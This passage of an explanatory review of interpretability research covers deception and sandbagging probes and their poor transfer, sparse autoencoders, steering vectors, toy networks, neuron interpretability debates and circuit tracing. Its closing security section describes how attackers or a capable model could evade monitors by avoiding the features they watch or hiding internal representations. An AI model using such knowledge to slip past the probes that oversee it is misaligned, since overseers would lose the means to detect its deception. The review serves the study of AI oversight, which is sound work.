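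One of the new datasets, AI Liar, contains 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are identical in both versions, and only the background information in the system prompt makes the answer a lie. The best probe scored 0.992 on this dataset. The other dataset, Roleplaying, contains 371 scenarios. The two versions of each scenario share a system prompt and a question, but one has an honest answer and the other a deceptive one. The best probe scored 0.706 on Roleplaying. Because Roleplaying supplies 742 of the 796 examples, the combined score of 0.722 mostly reflects performance on that dataset.

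The training pairs also define deception by context. A probe that responds only to the system prompt's effect on the model could do very well on AI Liar, but it would score 0.5 on Roleplaying, where that prompt is the same for both answers. The best probe's score of 0.706 on Roleplaying suggests that it also responds to something in the answers, though that could be a difference in tone rather than dishonesty.

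Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying in the 70-billion-parameter model, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the difference in model size explains the gap of 0.26. The evidence is mixed. They cite a study of probes for high-stakes conversations, in which the same method scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion. That gain of 0.03 is much smaller than the gap on Roleplaying, though the two properties may depend on size differently. In Kumar's tests, larger models did not generally transfer better.

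The same pattern appeared for two other properties. Scores for sycophancy probes, which here detect agreement with a user's false claim, fell only from 0.976 to 0.879 when the subject changed to arithmetic, because the new examples used the same template. Scores for probes that detect high-stakes situations fell from 0.996 to 0.774 when the data changed from invented single messages to longer conversations between people and an AI assistant. A probe's performance on new data seems to depend at least as much on similar surface form as on the property being nominally the same.

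### Choosing where the probe looks

Besides training on more varied data, another remedy is to restrict the activations a probe can use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on the Roleplaying dataset, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset.

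They first computed the top 100 principal components of the training activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They then added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights still came only from Roleplaying. Between 8 and 15 components were enough for the probe to perform nearly as well as one trained on the test data itself.

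| Test dataset | Ordinary probe | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

(Insider Trading Confirm is missing because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little to improve.)

The results in the last column require labelled examples of the new kind of deception, and a developer who had those could train on them directly. So Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to read the training texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, describe the contrast, and rate how likely it was to hold elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice. Keeping only these closed 78 per cent of the gap between the first and last columns for insider trading, but only 25 per cent for sandbagging.

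The result is good evidence that an ordinary probe can miss a more general signal in its own training data. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the ordinary probe did not help, which suggests that the probe relied most on the components that transfer worst. The result is weaker evidence for a single deception signal, because the searches selected 13, 7 and 14 components for the three test datasets, and only five components appeared in more than one selection.

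### Do sparse autoencoder features transfer better?

An SAE learns its features without labels, so its training does not favour the quirks of a particular probing dataset. If one of its features represented deception in general, a probe that used only this feature might ignore the surface cues that cause errors in an ordinary probe.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on answerability, meaning whether a model has the information to answer a question. They searched Gemma 2 SAEs with about 131,000 features for the ones that best predicted answerability on SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. The best features were right on about 80 per cent of new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90 per cent for an ordinary linear probe.

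They then tried the features and the linear probe on four other datasets. At the later of the two layers they tested, several features and the probe did well on equations, where the unanswerable examples contain an undefined variable. A few features matched the probe on questions similar to those in SQuAD. The features did badly on yes/no questions from BoolQ. On questions about people's ages, which the model could know only for real celebrities, the probe did badly but a few features did fairly well. Neither method was reliably better. Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference to either, so the failures came more from new kinds of question than from new phrasing.

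When Heindrich and colleagues searched for features on each dataset separately, they always found one that was more than 80 per cent accurate. But these were often different from the features that the SQuAD search had found, so someone who had only SQuAD would not know which feature to use for the other datasets. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature.

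*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 113 datasets. Eight of these were also tested on shifted examples, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes on SAE features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. SAE features do have the advantage that researchers can read their labels and remove irrelevant features. A probe for the phrase "living room", for example, included a feature labelled as objects and materials in scientific experiments. Cutting two of the probes from eight features to the most relevant one raised their AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. A third task, recognising politicians, seemed to need all eight.

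In a similar test, described in a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They then tested the probes on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and the SAE probes were worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The result is also a clear example of an ordinary probe working on new data. This change in data may be easier for a probe to handle than a move from instructed lies to sandbagging, because a jailbreak disguises a harmful request without changing what the user wants.

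Researchers disagree about what the comparison shows. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, argued that a complete and clean list of a model's concepts should have done better. He took the size of the gap to mean either that harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or that the SAEs are poor. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false even with a perfect SAE. He thought it would be fairer to test whether people can use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by removing irrelevant features, and the results were mixed.

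### Steering vectors

A spurious cue can make a steering vector change the wrong behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues published the first large test of this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy. They computed each vector as an average difference in activations, which is the usual method. Here the difference was between the answer to each question that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't.

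They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour. They defined steerability as the slope of the line relating this preference to the vector's strength. If the preference rises from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, the steerability is 2. A negative value means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

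Steerability varied a lot between questions on the same behaviour, and for several behaviours it was negative on almost half the questions. Averaging hides this, because a vector with a steerability of 3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half has an average of 1 and seems to work. Part of the variation came from answer position. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was option A, and others when it was B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the positions in the data used to make the vectors.

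They also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy to steer, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation measures only the order of the behaviours, however, and steering worked less well on average with the new prompts. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the new instructions had changed the model's normal behaviour more. This is a problem for safety, because developers often want steering to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show.

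The two models mostly agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, so much of the reliability seems to depend on the dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) followed this up by examining the individual activation differences that are averaged to make a steering vector. The average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector predicted steering success. For example, differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 to that average. Differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have the same average, but it summarises them much better because their similarity to it is above 0.99. How clearly the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups also predicted success.

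Researchers can calculate both measures before steering a model, so they can reject bad vectors without running steering experiments. But the measures depend only on the examples used to make the vector, so a vector could score well and still fail on a different kind of prompt.

Most of these tests use multiple-choice answers, and steering may affect open-ended writing differently. Bajwa and Poesio used their deception vectors to steer a model's activations for an honest transcript, and asked the model whether the assistant in the transcript had been deceptive. They also had the steered model write its own answers, and another language model rated how deceptive these were from 1 to 10. On Roleplaying, the strongest vector moved the model's judgement about a third of the way from its average for honest transcripts to its average for deceptive ones. The ratings of the model's own answers changed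 by at most 1.3 points from 6.7, but with only 24 answers per setting, small effects would be hard to see.

The probe that detected deception best on the new datasets was a poor steering vector. On AI Liar, adding its direction made the model slightly less likely to call a transcript deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio got better steering results, by this measure, with the difference between average activations, although it was usually worse at detecting deception.

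### Narrow data or no single property?

These failures have two main explanations. The training data may be too narrow, so the probe learns a side effect even though a more general signal exists. Or the model may have no single internal property that corresponds to a word such as "deception", in which case no probe could detect all deception with one direction.

Narrow training data explains probes' failures on new styles better than the idea that each style needs its own deception signal. If each style did, training Kumar's probes on four styles would not have improved their performance on styles they had never seen. Yoo and Skapars' results also support the narrow-data explanation. Once they removed the misleading components, weights learned from role-play alone could detect sandbagging fairly well.

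The evidence from new kinds of deception favours the second explanation, but less strongly. Probes transferred badly between instructed lies, role-play and MASK, and different instructions worked best for different datasets. Kumar also cites the first principal component's AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 as evidence against a single direction. This evidence is weak, because the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. His ordinary probes also use a single direction, and scored at least 0.998 on the data they were trained for.

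The labels may be part of the problem. Kumar's first dataset counts an answer as deceptive if the model was told to lie, even if the answer was true, while MASK counts an answer as deceptive if it contradicts the model's apparent belief. A probe could fail to transfer between them because the labels measure different things, regardless of what the model represents. Similarly, answerability covers both whether a passage contains a date and whether the model has heard of an actor, which might have little in common inside the model.

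Near-perfect results within one dataset don't show that a probe will work on others. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets, and nine scored at least 0.993. The activations clearly contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive examples in each dataset, but each probe could be using a different cue, including one that has nothing to do with deception.

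A better test would be to train probes on a growing number of kinds of deception and always test them on a kind left out of training. If narrow data is the main problem, the score on the left-out kind should rise as the training set becomes more varied. If it stays low, a shared signal becomes less likely. Kumar did this for styles, but none of these studies did it for kinds of deception. They also trained all their probes on lies that a prompt had asked for or encouraged. Kumar planned to include sandbagging but dropped it because the models rarely complied, so his results don't cover models that hide their abilities without being told to.

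Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. This works under either explanation if developers can list the kinds in advance and collect realistic examples of them. It gives little protection against kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

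## Do explanations of toy networks hold in large models?

A deception probe is hard to check partly because nobody knows in detail what a large model computes when it deceives. Researchers understand nearly all of the computation in some very small networks, and much of what they believe about features and circuits began with studies of those networks. A toy study uses a network, task or threat that is much simpler than the real one.

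Toy networks appeal to researchers mainly because the right answer is known. Researchers who choose the task can list every input with its correct output, and they often know from mathematics which algorithms could solve it. They can also inspect every weight. Toy networks take so little compute to train that researchers can train a hundred copies and check whether an explanation fits all of them, which would take far too much compute with a model like Claude.

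### A network that adds with trigonometry

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known complete explanation of a toy network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their one-layer transformer learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 positions, and they trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

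The network placed each number on a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it converted a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and did the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP then multiplied these values and combined the products according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

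The results are the coordinates of the point for a + b. To score a candidate answer c, the last step combined them with the coordinates of c:

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

With only one frequency, the correct answer scores only a little higher than its neighbours. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, scores cos(360°) = 1, and its neighbour 3 scores cos(330°) = 0.87. If the network also uses k = 5 and adds the two scores, the correct answer has a total score of 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

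A sum of five cosines of this form explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. The network failed when the researchers removed those frequencies and improved when they removed everything else. Few explanations of language models have passed such a strict test.

The study also explained why the network answered its training sums perfectly long before it suddenly improved on the others, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how badly it did on the training sums without them. They found that the trigonometric circuit had grown steadily while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that the sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised part.

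Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after working out the trained network's algorithm, so similar measures may not give the early warning of new abilities in large models that some researchers hoped for. Large models may also have fewer sudden changes to predict. Conmy, an interpretability researcher, wrote in a forum comment that grokking and similar abrupt transitions are much less common in language models than in toy models.

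### Small changes, other algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second way that a network can add. They fixed the attention so that the network weighted the two numbers equally instead of learning how much to attend to each. It still learned modular addition and placed the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently.

They call the procedure above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza starts by averaging the points for a and b. The average lies on a line halfway between them, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, and the final scores are roughly

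score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This still peaks at the right answer, but the peak shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 3 are exactly opposite, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 10 and 4 is also the centre, although the two pairs have different sums. Using several frequencies solves most of the problem on a 113-position clock, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

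As Zhong and colleagues moved from fixed to learned attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock. Some networks ran several copies of an algorithm in parallel, and others used circuits that fitted neither description. Both algorithms give correct answers and use circles, so a researcher who found circles could wrongly assume that the network used the Clock. McCracken and colleagues (2025) later argued that the two are versions of one more abstract algorithm. They may be right, but their abstract description leaves out the Pizza's prediction that the network will be least confident when a and b are opposite.

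Explanations changed even when researchers studied the same kind of network. In mathematics, a group is a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of its elements. Modular addition is one example, and another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that small networks learn any such rule by turning each element into a matrix. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for c, and uses the sum of the diagonal entries as the score for c. The score is highest when c is the correct combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case. The matrices a network learned varied between seeds.

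*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) disputes this account, based on networks trained on S5 and the larger group S6. Some neurons in these networks sort the rearrangements into large classes, called cosets. One coset might contain every rearrangement that moves the fifth object to third place. If the first rearrangement moves the fifth object to third place and the second moves whatever is in third place to first, the combination moves the fifth object to first. A network that tracks enough such facts can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

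Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) then found structure that neither group had described, and tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They also set a harder test, which was to use their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network with less computation than trying all 14,400 pairs. The proof ran three times faster and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained on S5. The earlier explanations on their own gave no useful guarantee.

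A failed proof shows that an explanation is incomplete, not that it is false, and the new explanation keeps parts of both earlier ones. But it took three attempts to find an explanation that meets this standard for just under half of these networks, even though they have a single hidden layer and researchers knew the task exactly and could inspect everything.

### How language models add

Large language models also add, so researchers can check whether they use the toy algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent a number partly as positions on circles with periods such as 10 and 100, and partly as a component that grows with the number's size, which together form a helix. Changing the activations along the helix changed the models' answers, and they argue that the models use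 a version of the Clock to combine the helices of the two numbers being added.

Other evidence suggests a messier process. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that traced arithmetic to small sets of neurons, each implementing a rule of thumb such as detecting that a number falls in a certain range. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit, which together give 95.

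These findings are compatible if the circles describe how models store numbers and the rules of thumb describe much of how models calculate with them. The circles have therefore carried over from toy networks better than the trigonometric identities have. The last-digit path in Claude adds numbers on a clock with ten positions, which resembles the toy network's method, but the toy network has nothing like the path that estimates size.

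### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues (2022) built a toy network for a different purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to know when a network would store more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial inputs x, lists of n features in which most entries were usually zero, and trained a network to compress each list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

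x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the input x to Wx, and its transpose Wᵀ expands Wx back to the original number of dimensions. The model then adds the constants b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so the hidden number is the first feature minus the second. The input (1, 0) gives 1, which expands to (1, −1), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0). The network also reconstructs (0, 1) correctly. But (1, 1) gives 0, which expands to (0, 0), so the network loses both features when they occur together. If each feature is present 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they occur together on only 1 per cent of inputs. Without superposition, the network would have to drop one feature and would be wrong whenever that feature was present, which is 10 per cent of the time.

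When features were common, the trained networks stored only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, often in regular patterns such as five directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of how features stored this way could be mistaken for another feature. If "dog" and "heart" are active at once, the sum of their directions could look like "apple".

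If language models also use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions, that would explain why their neurons often respond to unrelated concepts (polysemanticity). Since only a few features are active at a time, a second network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions might recover those features. This reasoning led to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The toy study showed that superposition can happen, but its inputs were sparse and mostly independent by design, and its training objective rewarded the network for recovering every feature. It couldn't show how far real models meet those conditions.

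The first large SAE study of a language model, in 2023, used a one-layer network with 512 MLP neurons, and its features looked remarkably clear. Results in larger models were less encouraging. Astral Codex Ten recalls that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to vaguely religious, awe-inspiring or seemingly unrelated text. SAEs also lost a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a leading SAE at one layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate extrapolates from scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find, but nobody in the discussion claimed that the loss was small.

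### Were the neurons tangled in the first place?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition, which he had helped to produce. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reanalyses InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis.

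The standard example of polysemanticity was an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

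The standard example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata looked for later neurons that recover it and found none. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His best evidence comes from retraining. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If the original network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, the new one should have mixed them too. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than for arbitrary mixtures.

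Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings during training. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons only seem to mix unrelated meanings. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Once decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali text turned out to involve "pr" words too.

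The main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of the poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single function.

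### Problems with the comparison

The essay contrasts the 90 per cent figure with a 2023 OpenAI project that found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and judged an explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activations.

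Hindustan Times reports Cammarata's new estimate that about 70 per cent of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. This is a closer comparison because it removes the difference between models, and the sampling error is only about four percentage points. But having one main meaning is an easier standard to meet than having an explanation that predicts the activations well. The Qwen figure is also easier to reach because it counts poles separately, so a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one meaning each.

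According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is a problem for the V-shape argument, because people can find something in common between almost any two things if they look long enough. A unifying description is justified only if it predicts new responses. The V-shape description partly does this, since it also covers pool tables and excludes round shapes.

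Earlier work on the same image model is also evidence against treating neurons as the only units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that weren't apparent in individual neurons. These detectors filled gaps in the known set of curve directions, so they are probably not just artifacts of the SAE. Cammarata's architectural explanation concerns the late layers, where the original network trained badly, and doesn't obviously account for missing detectors in the early layers.

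Even if every MLP neuron had a single clear function, some form of superposition could remain in the shared activations that carry information between layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, so about 1.6 million neurons write their outputs into the same 5,120 activations, and their output directions can't all be at right angles. Many SAEs and probes read these shared activations.

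### The companion paper and a test at other sizes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by Goodfire in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of its expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Most neurons contributed to circuits in one way, or in one way that was far more important than the rest.

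The researchers then had AI agents describe each neuron's function. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished random text from passages that activate a neuron with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron.

Predicting activations is much better evidence than counting neurons that seem to have one meaning. Comparison with random text is an easier test, because a description that mentions Colorado will separate a passage about Denver from most other text even if it leaves out something else that activates the neuron. One of the paper's examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a weaker position than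 the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

All their sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a little-known group called inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the ablation on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They measured the share of neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, this share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

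| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure looks better because it leaves out the "shared expert", a block of neurons that is active on every token. With that block included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. If one ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12 per cent to stay within the same loss. The group has not yet tested whether the neurons have single meanings, so these results don't contradict the 90 per cent claim. They do show that a larger model can be sparser in percentage terms and still have far more to explain on each token.

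Researchers outside Goodfire have also found that neurons are more useful than the superposition hypothesis implied. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's subject–verb agreement. For questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

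Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, networks that use sparse features to predict an MLP's output. In late layers, a substantial fraction of the active features closely matched individual neurons. The other features varied more between training runs, which may help explain why SAE features differ across seeds. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output and recovered fine-grained concepts better than a model reduced to its strongest neurons, but the reduced model was the more faithful replacement. The results support using neurons alongside learned features, but they don't show what the other features represent.

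*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, because researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what a million of them compute together. Nanda makes a similar objection, using the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The labels for the two neurons would be accurate but would not reveal the plan.

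### Circuit analysis on Chinchilla

The question of scale arose earlier for circuits than for neurons. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind applied methods from small models to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how the model gets from the content of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions, but did not try to explain how it knows the answer.

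Three existing tools worked without major changes. The researchers calculated how much each component directly raises the score of the correct letter, used patching to test which components matter, and looked at where the attention heads attend. This narrowed thousands of components to a small set, including "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct answer and copy it into the output.

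Lieberum and colleagues studied how attention heads find the right label. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and attends where they match. The researchers reduced the queries and keys to a few dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions labelled A to D. Those dimensions partly represented position in a list. Roughly, when the answer is the second item, an earlier part of the model marks it as second, and the head attends to the second label.

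The explanation weakened when Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels with random letters. Most people would consider that change trivial, and a complete explanation would have carried over, because position in the list should matter in the same way whatever the labels are. Instead, the explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did, and the researchers concluded that the heads use other information as well. The tools had found the right heads, but the researchers couldn't fully describe the information those heads were using. This problem didn't come from the size of the model or the resources needed for the search.

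### The cost and coverage of circuit tracing

In March 2025, Anthropic made the most ambitious attempt to trace circuits in a deployed model. Its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they replaced the MLPs with these features, added correction terms for whatever the features missed, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the output. They then removed the weak connections, grouped related features by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

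TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when Claude was asked to complete a rhyme for "grab it", features for suitable rhyming words, including "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Nobody had derived this finding from a toy network, and the researchers had expected a different result.

The researchers reported that the method gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come mostly from that quarter. Even then, each explanation covered only a fraction of the computation. When they ran the transcoder without correction terms in a smaller 18-layer model, its most likely next word matched the original model's about half the time. The method also held the attention patterns fixed, so the researchers could use the fact that a head attended to a word but could not explain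 why it did. A person needed several hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Working with neurons avoids some of this work. Arora and colleagues' method needs no transcoder, so researchers don't have to train one or deal with its reconstruction errors. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues showed that agents can also write the descriptions, which reduces human labour. Cammarata argues that neurons get easier to understand as more of them are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with secret architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

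Li and Subramani found variation between prompts, so after tracing a circuit of 100 neurons for one prompt, researchers may have to start again for the next, even if single neurons become easier to explain. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 1,000-token answer from Gemma 3 involves 286 million neuron activations. Many will be repeats, and most will be irrelevant to any particular question, but a claim that none of them does something harmful would have to cover them all.

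### Which toy results carried over

Interpretability tools have carried over best to large models. Patching and ablation work on a 70-billion-parameter model much as they do on a small one, and researchers can check each result on the model they are studying. Some mechanisms have carried over too, including induction heads, which researchers first described in small attention-only transformers, and the circles that language models use to represent numbers.

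The superposition hypothesis was useful, though it is now less certain. It led to SAEs, which found many interpretable features, but their success doesn't establish that the hypothesis was right about neurons. Cammarata's retraining experiment seriously challenges it in one image model. For language models, the evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that many MLP neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers believed in 2023. Nobody has shown that reading these neurons one at a time gives a complete account.

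Explanations of large models have not been as complete as those of toy networks. Nanda and colleagues could replace nearly all of their network's output with five cosines. No comparable formula exists for Chinchilla's answer-letter heads, let alone for Claude. The group-operation studies suggest that size is only part of the reason, because researchers also disagreed about networks with one hidden layer. They resolved much of the disagreement by training many copies and checking every possible input, and neither is feasible for a large language model.

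## Why are toy-scale results a problem for security?

An incomplete explanation of a large model is tolerable in science because later work can correct it. The gaps matter more when a developer relies on the explanation to prevent harm.

In security use, a user, someone who tampered with the training data, or the model itself may be trying to hide the harmful behaviour that a method has to detect or rule out. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) uses a standard definition of security as building systems that stay dependable despite malice, error and bad luck, whereas scientists usually have to worry only about the last two.

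Using interpretability for security differs from using it for science in four ways: an opponent may choose the inputs, the harmful event is usually rare, the method can fail without anyone noticing, and developers often want to claim that something is absent.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Researchers usually report a method's average performance on inputs they selected, whereas an attacker looks for inputs on which it fails. Suppose a detector misses a random 1 per cent of harmful prompts. An attacker who tries 100 rewordings of a prompt has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63), even without learning from failed attempts.

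Opponents can also adapt. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor uses could look for inputs that don't activate them. They also warn that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that are hard to analyse. We can't learn much about this from the toy networks in the previous section, because nothing in their training rewarded hiding their algorithms.

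### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The 1 per cent figure is realistic, since *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the paper on Apollo's probes, also considers a threshold with that false positive rate. The detector produces

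100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999 false alarms
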